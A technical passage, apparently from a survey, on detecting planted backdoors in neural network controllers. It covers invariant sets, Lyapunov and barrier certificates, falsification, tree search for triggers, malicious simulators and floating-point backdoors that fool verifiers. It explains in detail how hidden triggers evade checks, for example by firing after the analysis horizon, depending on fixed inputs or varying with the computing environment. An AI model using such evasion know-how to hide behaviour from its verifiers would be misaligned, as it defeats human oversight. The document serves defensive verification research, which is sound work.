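For control software with k branches, the number of possible branch sequences also grows with the horizon H, as kᴴ. Tsujio and colleagues group these sequences into a tree and write that this makes the reachability analysis linear in the horizon. But each node has k children, so the tree still has kᴴ leaves, and the method saves work only where it can discard branches early.

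### Failures that appear late

Tsujio and colleagues point out that a series of apparently harmless control decisions can add up to a failure long after the first one. A search over a short horizon misses such failures. If the tank can start anywhere from 0 to 9 m, 0.74 percent of starts lead to an unsafe level within three updates and 2.2 percent within seven, because higher starting levels take longer to fall into the trigger region.

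Longer runs can therefore reduce the total number of simulated updates. A random search with three updates per run needs 402 starts for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation, or about 1,200 updates in total. With seven updates per run it needs 136 starts, or about 950 updates. Running past seven updates finds no more violations, because every normal run is below the trigger region by then and stays there.

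For most systems, nobody knows in advance how long a time horizon the analysis needs to cover. The docking benchmark ends after 40 seconds, but a spacecraft that respects the speed limit needs at least 340 seconds to reach its target from the closest starting point. So even a complete proof for the benchmark would cover only the beginning of the maneuver.

A controller with memory could be designed to delay its hidden behavior. Suppose the tank's controller counted its updates and commanded 25 at the thousandth one, whatever the level. No analysis with a horizon of 500 updates could find this. According to Tsujio and colleagues, an analyst can handle a controller with finite memory by adding its memory variables to the state. For the tank, the state would then be the level and the counter.

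### Invariant sets

A proof without a time limit needs a set of states that the closed loop can never leave, which control engineers call an invariant set. It has to meet three conditions:

- It contains every permitted starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From every state in the set, the closed loop's next state is also in the set.

Checking the last condition requires analyzing only one control period. If every state in the set is still in the set after one update, the state also stays in the set after every later update. The plant must also stay out of the unsafe set between updates.

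In the tank, the levels from 0 up to but not including 7 m form an invariant set, because the normal command takes each of them to a level between 0.5 and 6.8 m. If a start below 9 m has not led to the hidden command within seven updates, the level is by then below 6.92 m, which is inside the invariant set. Seven updates of reachability analysis are therefore enough to decide whether every start is safe for all time.

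Finding an invariant set is harder with more variables. A common approach uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive everywhere else. It works like a measure of energy: if V falls at every update, the state can't climb back to where V is larger. Li and colleagues explain how to check this with the verifier α,β-CROWN. The analyst chooses a box B, a level ρ, and a number κ between 0 and 1. The candidate invariant set consists of the states in B with V(x) < ρ. If g(x) is the next state after x, the verifier has to prove that every x in B satisfies

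V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

The first alternative exempts states outside the candidate set, because the verifier accepts only boxes as input and the candidate set is usually not a box.

For the tank, let V(x) = (x − 5)² and let B run from 0 to 9 m. The normal command multiplies the distance from 5 m by 0.9, so it multiplies V by 0.81 and κ can be 0.19. With ρ = 4, the condition holds, which proves that a level that starts between 3 and 7 m stays in that range forever. With ρ = 9, the candidate set runs from 2 to 8 m, and the check fails because a level of 7.01 m leads to 9.51 m, which is outside B.

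That failure locates the trigger region without a run that reaches it. Similarly, for the controller that counts to a thousand, a check over a single control period would fail at the count that triggers the hidden command, provided the state includes the counter.

A certificate's coverage depends on the choice of V. The symmetric function above proves safety for 4 m of the tank's 9 m range, although all levels below 7 m are safe. The largest invariant set leaves out only the seven bands that lead to the hidden command and covers 97.8 percent of the range.

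Li and colleagues also give a condition for systems with disturbances, which lets V rise by up to ψ(w) when the disturbance is w, as long as ψ(w) never exceeds a bound ν and ν/κ is at most ρ. Suppose waves shift the tank's level by up to 5 mm per update, and let V be the distance from 5 m. Then V after the update is at most 0.9V + 0.005, so κ is 0.1 and ν/κ is 0.05 m. Any ρ from 0.05 m to just under 2 m gives an invariant set. The disturbances do not build up over time, because the normal command removes a tenth of the distance at every update.

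### Barrier functions

For plants that move continuously, a barrier function h describes the safe states as those with h(x) ≥ 0. If the controller computes u = π(x), the condition is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes along a run. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h doesn't have to guide the system toward a particular state.

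This condition assumes that the controller reacts continuously. In the tank, h(x) = 8 − x satisfies it with α = 3 even in the trigger region, where the level rises at 2.5 m per control period. This proves that a continuously controlled tank starting at or below 8 m never exceeds 8 m. But the actual controller holds its command for a full period, and a level that starts at 7.75 m reaches 9.50 m at the fourth update. An analyst therefore has to use a condition that compares one update with the next, like the one for Lyapunov functions above.

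A control barrier function meets the weaker condition that at each state, some permitted command satisfies the inequality. Li and colleagues consider plants whose motion depends linearly on the command and whose permitted commands form a polytope, a region with flat sides. For these plants, the verifier needs to check only the polytope's corners. A valid control barrier function proves that a safe controller could exist, but gives no evidence that a particular network outputs the safe commands. For example, if the tank's valve allows commands from −5 to 25, a safe command is available at 7.01 m, but the controller still commands 25.

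### How the check scales

Checking an invariant set or barrier function doesn't depend on the time horizon, but it still depends on the number of state variables. α,β-CROWN first uses gradients to search for a state that violates the condition the set or function must satisfy. If it finds none, it bounds the condition over the whole box of states, then splits the box wherever the bound is inconclusive. One rule is to split along the variable with the largest product of range and slope in the linear bound. Li and colleagues write that the tool can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

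Suppose checking a condition required splitting the box into pieces a sixteenth as wide in every variable, and the processor could handle 50,000 pieces per second. Two variables would require 256 pieces. Six would require 17 million, which would take about six minutes, and twelve would require 2.8 × 10¹⁴, which would take about 180 years. Selective splitting can reduce these numbers considerably, but the tool still needs small pieces around a narrow trigger region. The tutorial's worked example of a Lyapunov check uses a Van der Pol oscillator, which has only two state variables.

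The gradient search can easily miss a narrow trigger region, for the same reasons that searches over runs can, but a piece that contains the region can never pass the bounding step.

### When no certificate turns up

If the verifier runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. As with any unknown verdict, the system may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose. Here, the function V may also be a poor choice.

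Even a definite counterexample to the Lyapunov condition may be harmless. Suppose the hidden command were u = 10, which lifts the tank's level from 7.01 to 8.01 m, and the level then sinks back toward 5 m. With V(x) = (x − 5)² and ρ = 9, the check fails because V more than doubles at that update. But a simpler argument proves that no start below 9 m leads to danger. Every level from 0 up to 9 m leads to a level below 8.6 m, so this range is invariant. The Lyapunov condition also requires the level to move steadily toward 5 m, which isn't necessary for safety.

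A counterexample to the condition is therefore a state to investigate. To find out whether it matters, an analyst has to check whether the closed loop can reach it from the initial set, for example by working backward from it, and then simulate the system from that state.

Li and colleagues also cover methods that train the controller and its certificate together, so that the verifier can handle both. Someone who receives a finished network and suspects hidden behavior can train only the certificate. If that fails, a reachability analysis over a finite horizon may still succeed, but its proof holds only for that horizon.

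## Trials on controllers with planted or rare failures

The evidence so far comes from the invented tank and from benchmark controllers that nobody had tampered with. A direct test would be to plant a trigger in a neural network controller, give the controller to people who don't know where the trigger is, and count how often they find it using falsification and reachability analysis. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such study from 2025 or 2026. Tsujio and colleagues combined both kinds of tools, but they searched hand-written control code with nothing planted in it.

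The existing trials are therefore indirect evidence, because they use other search methods, test for failures that arose by accident, or start from a known trigger.

### Tree search for planted triggers

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for planted triggers in controllers that can be run in a simulator but not inspected. In its continuous-control experiments, two simulated robots compete to reach a goal, and the controller of one robot, the victim, switches to failing behavior when the opponent makes a particular sequence of movements. The search controls the opponent. It works much like falsification, but its score is the victim's negated reward instead of the robustness of an STL formula.

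Plan2Cleanse builds the opponent's sequence one movement at a time, in a tree whose branches are the sequences tried so far:

1. Follow the tree to the end of a branch.
2. Add a movement. With a fixed probability, pick it at random from all possible movements. Otherwise, pick it at random from the neighborhood of the best-scoring movement tried at this point.
3. Simulate the rest of the run and add up the reversed rewards.
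4. Pass the highest score back along the branch, so that later rounds extend the most damaging sequences.

A second set of experiments used a simulated mobile network in which the controller assigns phones to base stations and sets the transmission power. One phone presents the trigger through the measurements it sends.

Chen and colleagues built ten backdoored controllers per environment and ran each method with 500 random seeds, allowing up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table shows the share of seeds for which each method found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent to provoke failures.

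| Controller | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot ("Ant") | 59% | 60% | 95% |
| Humanoid | 3% | 61% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, trigger nearly always takes effect | 1.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Mobile network, trigger sometimes takes effect | 2.0% | 48% | 91% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely takes effect | 1.5% | 12% | 74% |

If the backdoored humanoids were all about equally hard to search, random search found a trigger roughly once in 33,000 episodes, while tree search almost always found one within 1,000. The victim's reward therefore probably started to fall before the opponent had completed the trigger, which gave tree search a signal to follow. The tank's hidden command produces no such early signal, so tree search would have no advantage there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating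 it with different random seeds.

The search could have found ordinary weaknesses instead of the planted behavior, since any sequence that makes the humanoid fall counts as a trigger. This is less likely because the same search found no triggers in clean controllers, and the sequences it recovered from backdoored controllers are close to the planted ones.

A third, weaker argument comes from Chen and colleagues, who take the success of their countermeasure as a sign that they found the real triggers. The countermeasure replans the robot's moves when the opponent's movements resemble a known trigger, and it raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 35 to 53 percent. But a clean controller won only 47 percent of its matches, so some of the gain is probably due to better planning in general.

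In the mobile network, triggers were also harder to detect near a base station, where the strong signal masked the damage. A search by simulation has the same problem when it tests a planted behavior under conditions where the behavior does little harm.

### Rare failures that nobody planted

An accidental failure can be rarer than any of these triggers. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid with 21 joint movements that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one of every 110,000 episodes started from random standing poses. A random search would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the training run, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall.

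Earlier versions of an agent fail much more often than the final version, and the training run records which starting conditions made them fail. Uesato and colleagues train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. They then sample many starting conditions, simulate only the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeat this until the agent fails.

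The table shows the median number of episodes before the first failure, over five agents in each of two domains. The driving agent fails if it hits a wall, and its starting condition is the shape of the track.

| Agent | Random search | Search with the learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, repeating the starts that had failed during training took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. The predictor's advantage therefore comes from generalizing to new starts.

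The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, and Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient if they don't. A planted trigger breaks this assumption because nothing would make earlier versions fail near it.

The predictor can then make the search worse than random. Suppose it rates a tenth of all starts as risky, but the trigger lies in the other nine tenths. If each simulation uses the riskiest of 100 sampled starts, the search would try a start outside the risky tenth only about once in 38,000 simulations. Someone who receives a finished controller may also lack the training records.

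Uesato and colleagues also use the predictor to estimate how often the agent fails. They simulate each start with a probability proportional to √f, where f is its predicted failure probability, and weight each failure in proportion to 1/√f to correct for the uneven sampling. The estimate is unbiased as long as f is above zero wherever failures occur. But if f is tiny around a trigger, most estimates will include no failures from there and a few will include one with a huge weight, so a single estimate would probably leave the trigger out.

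Researchers have since used rare-event methods to detect backdoors. Chen and colleagues describe REStore, a 2024 method that uses rare-event simulation to recover triggers from classifiers.

### A trigger beside a charging station

*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) presents a backdoored controller simple enough to serve as a test case. It drives a simulated two-wheeled robot of the kind that checks inventory in a shop. Its five inputs are the robot's two position coordinates, its heading and the two coordinates of its goal. The backdoor activates when the robot is inside a 20 by 20 cm square around the charging station at (350, 350) cm. The controller then either stops both wheels or multiplies their speeds by ten, depending on the version. The researchers demonstrated both effects in simulation but ran no search tool on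 the controller.

Suppose the robot works in a 4 m by 4 m area. The trigger region covers 0.25 percent of it, so on average one in 400 random starts lands there. By the sampling formula from the section on state variables, a 95 percent chance of at least one hit takes 1,197 random starts, regardless of heading and goal.

Each run tests the states along the robot's path as well as its starting point. If the robot drove in a straight line from a random start to a random goal, it would cross the region about 2.3 percent of the time, so about 130 runs would give a 95 percent chance of crossing it at least once.

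A single run that sends the robot to the charger is enough to find the trigger, since the charger is at the center of the region. Unlike the tank's level, the robot can't jump over the region between two updates. The network imitates a formula that sets a forward speed of 0.2 times the distance to the goal per second, and the controller updates every 0.2 seconds. A robot heading straight for the charger thus covers 4 percent of the remaining distance per update, which is 4 mm at the edge of the region.

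The choice of scenario therefore matters far more here than the choice of search algorithm. The failure appears at once in tests that include recharging, but may never appear in tests that cover only the robot's daily round through the shop.

The time horizon also matters. From 2 m away, the robot needs 74 updates, or about 15 seconds, to get within 10 cm of the charger. After 50 updates, the number of control periods in several of the competition's benchmarks, it would still be 26 cm away, so a proof over that horizon would be correct but would miss the trigger.

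The search also needs a requirement that the failure violates. In the stopping version, the robot came to rest at (342, 346) cm, 8.9 cm from the charger. Stopping there satisfies a requirement never to hit anything. It also satisfies a requirement to get within 10 cm of the charger, with a robustness of 1.1 cm. If the requirement is to get within 5 cm, the robustness is −3.9 cm and the run is a counterexample. Even then, an engineer might not recognize the cause. Younesi and colleagues note that a stop at this place looks like an ordinary malfunction.

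In the other version, the effect depends on the goal. According to the formula, a robot arriving at the charger enters the region at only about 2 cm per second, so ten times that is still slow. A robot leaving the charger for a goal 2 m away would move at 4 m per second instead of 0.4. If the requirement is a speed limit, a search would find a much larger violation in departures than in arrivals.

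This version may also be easier to detect from outside the region. There, the factor applied to the wheel speeds differed from its normal value of about 1 by 0.3 on average, compared with 0.01 for the stopping version. If the factor rises gradually near the edge of the region, a search guided by speed could follow that rise into the region. The published averages don't show whether the difference occurs near the edge or is spread over the whole path.

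### Computing whether a trigger can be reached

When the trigger is known, reachability analysis can be used to find the states that lead to it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, computed these states for a simulated self-driving car with a backdoored neural network controller. The state consists of the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and the trigger is a set of combinations of these values. The analysis looks for every state from which some permitted behavior of the car ahead leads into that set.

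The researchers treated the controller's effect on the motion as unknown. They had no equations to work backward through, so they fitted a linear model to simulation data. Its ten variables are products of the three original ones, such as the square of the car's speed times the gap. They then solved the Hamilton-Jacobi equation backward from the trigger set for times up to 10 seconds.

To test the result, they sampled 1,000 starting states from the computed sets and simulated them with the actual network controller. More than 99 percent reached the trigger, so the computed sets contain few false alarms and the model was accurate enough to plan with. This was an early demonstration that an analyst can compute which starting states lead to a trigger region for a learned controller, at least with three state variables.

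The test doesn't show whether the sets are complete, because the researchers sampled no starting states outside them. In the tank, a "backward reachable set" containing only the trigger region, from 7.00 to 7.02 m, would score 100 percent on the same test but leave out six of the seven dangerous bands and 90 percent of the dangerous levels.

The fitted model also comes with only a loose error bound. If ε is the largest error in one step, N the number of model variables and γ a number below 1 that limits how much of an error the model carries into the next step, the accumulated error is at most

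εN / (1 − γ).

The bound holds for any number of steps. In a three-variable example from the same study, the largest carry-over factor is 0.997, so the bound is 1,000 times the one-step error. The sets are therefore estimates, and a safety proof can't rely on them.

Later methods compute outer as well as inner approximations, so they can guarantee that they miss no state in the model they analyze. Examples are the tool by Albool and Shoukry and the algorithms in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. *The FABRIC Strategy* notes that backward analysis has received far less attention than forward analysis, partly because the known techniques scale poorly. The studies discussed here include no trial of either method on a planted trigger.

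A defender who doesn't know the trigger can work backward from the collision instead, as in the tank.

### Checking the network on its own

Formal checks for backdoors exist for image classifiers, where a trigger is typically a small patch that makes the network assign the attacker's label to almost any image. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) combines random sampling of images with a method that passes sets of possible inputs through the network. The check either supports the claim that no patch of a given size works on more than a chosen share of images, or produces a trigger.

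Sampling makes this feasible because a trigger that works on most images will often work on several random images at once. A patch that succeeds on 90 percent of all images succeeds on five random ones with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If such a patch existed, a set computation could prove that no patch fools the network on all five images for at most 41 percent of random groups. Proofs for four random groups in a row would have a probability of less than 3 percent, so they are good evidence against a trigger that strong.

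Controllers have no labels, so the check must define failure differently. For the robot, the position can replace the patch, and the heading and goal can replace the image. A working controller stops both wheels only at the goal. An analyst could therefore pick five random combinations of heading and distant goal and try to prove that no single position stops both wheels for all five.

The computation would divide the 4 by 4 m area into 400 squares of 20 cm and bound the wheel speeds for each square under each of the five combinations. This takes 2,000 set computations before any further splitting. A square passes if at least one combination is proven to keep the wheels turning. No square inside the trigger region could pass. The check needs no simulation, plant equations or time horizon.

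The method works for this robot because the trigger does not depend on the heading or the goal. Younesi and colleagues mention triggers that also require a particular heading or goal. If a trigger required a heading within 5 percent of the full circle, the chance that five random headings would all satisfy it would be about three in ten million. The proof would then succeed everywhere, and the hidden behavior would remain. To exclude such a trigger, the analyst has to bound the network over all five inputs together, which brings back the growth in the number of pieces.

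Other defenses built for classifiers have worked less well on controllers. Neural Cleanse reconstructs, for each label, the smallest change to an image that produces that label. Younesi and colleagues point out that its reliance on discrete labels and pixel patterns limits its use for controllers with continuous inputs. Even with discrete actions and image inputs, it did poorly in tests by Chen and colleagues. On the video game Breakout, it lowered a backdoored agent's score from 16.3 to 6.5 under attack and from 22.9 to 8.2 without an attack.

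## When the model that was searched differs from the plant that runs

Falsification and reachability analysis both examine a model of the closed loop, which consists of plant equations or a simulator, a schedule of control updates, a list of inputs with their permitted ranges, and a copy of the network. If any of these differs from the real system, a sound proof about the model may not hold for the plant, and a counterexample found in the model may not occur in the plant.

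### Timing

On the competition's single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved the controller safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the disagreement to immrax's assumption of continuous feedback. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 during the period from 0.5 to 1 second. The actual controller updates every 0.05 seconds, so it has ten control periods to bring the angle down. In immrax's run, which starts from the upper corner of the initial set, the angle is still above 1 after 0.5 seconds. Only the three proofs apply to the actual controller.

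A controller can do worse when it reacts faster. In the tank, a held command keeps its full strength for the whole period, so each period removes 10 percent of the distance to 5 m. A continuously updated command weakens as the level falls and removes only 9.5 percent. After ten periods, a tank that starts at 8 m is at 6.05 m with held commands and at 6.10 m with continuously updated ones. If the requirement were to be below 6.08 m by then, only the held commands would meet it. A similar effect may explain the pendulum result.

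*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) treats continuous control as the limit in which the control period shrinks to zero. This approximation suits controllers that update much faster than the plant moves. For the tank, the violation does not appear under this approximation, as an earlier section showed.

Control periods can also vary in operation. The table shows what happens from two starting states if every period is 2 percent longer than in the model (levels in meters).

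| Start | Modeled period, updates 5 and 6 | Longer period, updates 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.40 | 7.008, then 9.508 | 6.985, then 6.783 |
| 8.45 | 7.037, then 6.833 | 7.015, then 9.565 |

The known counterexample at 8.40 m disappears, and a start that is safe in the model becomes dangerous. An analyst can guard against this by allowing the period to vary. If each period may be up to 2 percent shorter or longer, any start from 8.350 to 8.459 m may lead to the hidden command after five updates, a band 11 cm wide instead of 3.4 cm. Splitting the band further doesn't help, because the outcome depends on both the timing and the starting level.

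### Errors in the plant model

Even converting a plant from continuous to discrete time introduces an error. The competition's discrete-time plants use forward Euler integration, which assumes that the state keeps changing at its current rate for the whole step. When simulated in ten such steps, a body that accelerates evenly from rest covers only 90 percent of the true distance. A proof for the discrete version therefore guarantees little about the continuous plant unless the analyst also bounds this error.

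Tsujio and colleagues allow for model error by enlarging the reachable set at every step, but they assume that the bound on the error is given. They also trained their neural network model of the plant on data from a simulator, so an error measured on that data would show how far the model is from the simulator, not from a physical tank or engine. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* computes exact reachable sets, but it models the plant with a second recurrent network, so the sets are exact only for that network.

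A larger bound on the model error makes the analysis less precise. If the tank model may be wrong by up to 5 mm per update, the starts that may lead to the hidden command after five updates run from 8.352 to 8.456 m, a band three times as wide as before. If the error can reach 2.6 cm per update, this band merges with the one for four updates, and the analysis can't prove any start between 7.91 and 8.60 m safe.

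How the error may change over time also matters. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, the acceleration has an unknown error of at most 0.0001. JuliaReach's developers modeled it as a constant, which leaves out errors that change sign during a run. Uncorrected, an error this size moves the vehicle by only about 5 mm in 10 seconds, so the simplification probably made no difference there, but it could in other systems. For example, if the tank's controller overcorrected, so that each update multiplied the distance from 5 m by −0.9, an error that alternated between +5 and −5 mm could shift the level by almost 5 cm, while a constant error of 5 mm per update would never shift it by more than 5 mm.

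Engineers typically fit and check a plant model on data from normal operation, so the model may be untested at the commands that hidden behavior produces. The tank's normal commands lie between −4 and 5, so a model checked only on that data has not been compared with the plant at a command of 25. If the model wrongly limits the inflow to 15, the modeled level rises from 7.01 to only 8.51 m, and both falsification and reachability analysis find the tank safe.

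### A simulator from an untrusted source

Someone can also make a simulator inaccurate on purpose. Rathbun and colleagues point out that engineers often train controllers in simulators or on cloud services provided by others. They show that a malicious developer can plant a backdoor by subtly changing the simulator's mechanics, without seeing or altering the training rewards. The planted behavior carried over to real robots, in what they describe as the first demonstration of its kind.

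Their experiments concern training, but a search for hidden behavior depends on the simulator in the same way. If the supplier of the tank's controller also supplied a simulator in which the level never rises above 8.9 m, no falsification tool could find a violation. A proof based on the supplier's equations would be correct for those equations but would not show that the real tank is safe. Repeating the search or checking its results in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

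The analyst therefore needs a plant model from an independent source, or recordings from the physical plant to compare with the simulator. The recordings should include unusual commands where these are safe to try. Checking the network on its own, as in the previous section, also helps because it requires no plant model.

### Inputs that the analysis holds fixed

A controller's inputs often include more than the plant's state. The network in the cruise control benchmark has five inputs: the car's speed, its distance from the car ahead, the relative speed, the set speed and the desired time gap. The benchmark fixes the set speed at 30 and the time gap at 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved the system safe, but only for those values. None of the proofs would cover a trigger that required a set speed of 27.

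An analyst can include the two settings as state variables that never change during a run, which raises the number of state variables from six to eight. Dividing each setting's range into 16 parts would multiply the number of pieces by 256. A random search needs 400 times as many runs to find a trigger that requires each setting to lie in a particular 5 percent of its range.

The controller's memory of its last instruction is also an input. The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark has nine networks, one for each instruction the system may have given the pilot a second earlier. Every run starts with the instruction "clear of conflict", so an analysis examines the other eight networks only in situations the closed loop reaches within ten steps. A complete check would have to start from each of the nine previous instructions.

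A recurrent controller's memory is a list of numbers, one for each hidden unit. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* assumes that they all start at zero, although its method can be extended to other starting values. After an hour of running, a controller will usually hold other values. Covering every possible memory of a network with 64 hidden units would add 64 state variables, so the analyst would need some way to limit which combinations can occur.

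The table shows how extra conditions on the tank's trigger affect the search. Its figures are for runs in which the time and the water temperature barely change. The third column gives the number of random starts needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. The last column applies the earlier limit on set computations per round of halving, for a single dangerous band and tight enclosures.

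| Conditions besides the level | Continuous variables | Random starts | Set computations per round, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 136 | 4 |
| A particular 10 minutes of the day | 2 | 19,800 | 16 |
| Also one of four operating modes | 2, for each of 4 modes | 79,000 | 64 |
| Also a particular 1 degree out of a 20-degree temperature range | 3, for each of 4 modes | 1.6 million | 192 |

If the trigger works only at three in the morning and the analyst sets the clock to noon, no number of runs will find it.

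Bounding the command at each update over the whole range of an omitted input takes less computation than adding state variables. The analysis treats the input as if it could take any value at any time. For the tank, this raises an alarm whatever time of day the trigger uses. But it also allows combinations that never occur, such as a clock that jumps from noon to midnight between updates, so it causes more false alarms.

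Neither option works well for raw camera images, which have thousands of pixels. Instead, analysts usually describe how far the controller's estimate of the state can be from the true state.

### States known only with error

Lin and colleagues took this approach with the taxiing airplane from their third experiment. The airplane must stay within 10 m of the runway's center line for 20 seconds. The image network estimates the airplane's heading and its distance from the center line, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

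The proof holds for error bounds that cover 99.68 percent of the test images. With bounds that cover 99.7 percent, or about one more image in every 5,000, the worst errors can drive the airplane off the runway.

About one test image in 300 had an error outside the verified bounds. If the camera delivered ten independent images per second, nearly half of all 20-second runs would include such an image. The proof does not cover those runs, although one bad image need not cause an accident, since the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every moment. The test images came from a flight simulator, so errors with a real camera may be larger.

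The calculation can also help engineers improve the controller. Lin and colleagues found other settings of the steering formula that stay safe at 99.7 percent. If the formula reacts too strongly to the estimated distance from the center line, the airplane overcorrects and leaves the runway. If it reacts too strongly to the estimated heading, the airplane drifts off while appearing aligned.

They calculated how long a rover can safely drive with its headlights off, given that its position error grows in the dark. Turning on the lights resets the error to zero, so the rover can keep its uncertainty within the range that the proof covers.

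For the tank, a level sensor with an error of up to 5 mm affects both the normal command and when the hidden command switches on. The starting levels that may lead to the hidden command after five updates then run from 8.375 to 8.433 m, a range 5.8 cm wide instead of 3.4 cm. This error widens the range less than a 5 mm error in the plant model would, because only a tenth of the sensor error carries over to the level at the next update.

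### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs about neural networks treat their weights and outputs as real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. The outcome can also depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the processor, the software and the number of inputs processed together.

Ordinary rounding errors are usually small. In the common 32-bit format, the thresholds of the tank's four ReLU units are off by up to 0.00000024 m each. The next layer multiplies their combined output by 27,000, so contributions that should cancel can leave a command of up to about 0.02. A command that large changes the level by 2 mm per update. An analyst can add this error to the enclosure like any other bounded error.

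*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed early on that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantees. Like the later experiments described here, it used image classifiers, for which verifiers typically try to prove that no image within a given distance of the original gets a different label.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the safety margins of one such method are large enough to absorb rounding. For three ordinary networks, a search found false proofs only at distances of about 0.000002 or less, far below the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3. When an adversary altered the weights, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search refuted 0.25, 2.5 and 7.9 percent of their proofs at the standard distances. These figures are minimums because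 the search may have missed some false proofs.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a network's behavior can depend on the computing environment it runs in. They built classifiers with backdoors triggered by features of that environment, such as its number format, instead of by the input. One classifier labeled 98 percent of test images correctly in one environment and 0.1 percent in another. They tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, and every one missed some of the backdoors. If a controller had such a backdoor, a search over states and inputs on the analyst's own computer could find no unsafe behavior even if it covered every state.

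Szász and colleagues explain that calculating with higher precision during verification does not solve the problem, because the result still describes the theoretical network. They and the other studies suggest several remedies:

- Run the search on the deployed implementation. This suits falsification, which only needs to run the controller. The engineer connects the actual control computer to the plant simulator.
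- Make the deployed computation deterministic, and have the verifier use the same number format, rounding rules and order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then valid for the deployed network.
- Use fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, or a quantized network, which stores its numbers in a simpler format.
- Bound the difference between the deployed and the theoretical output separately, and require the proof to have at least that much margin.

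Murray uses the last of these. His method rejected every proof that his search had refuted, and it rejected few valid proofs on most of the networks. It takes milliseconds per image. It covers ReLU networks but not those with sigmoid or tanh units, which several of the competition's controllers use. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) analyzes the network's program code instead of a mathematical description.

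The remedies may be harder to apply on the small embedded computers that often run controllers. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) notes that engineers mostly verify networks on ordinary computers and servers, and describes the remedies proposed in earlier work as far too inefficient for practical use. Murray's running times suggest that this judgment is too pessimistic for small ReLU classifiers. For a controller, the enclosure would also have to include the bound on the rounding error at every update, along with the errors from timing, the plant model and the sensors.
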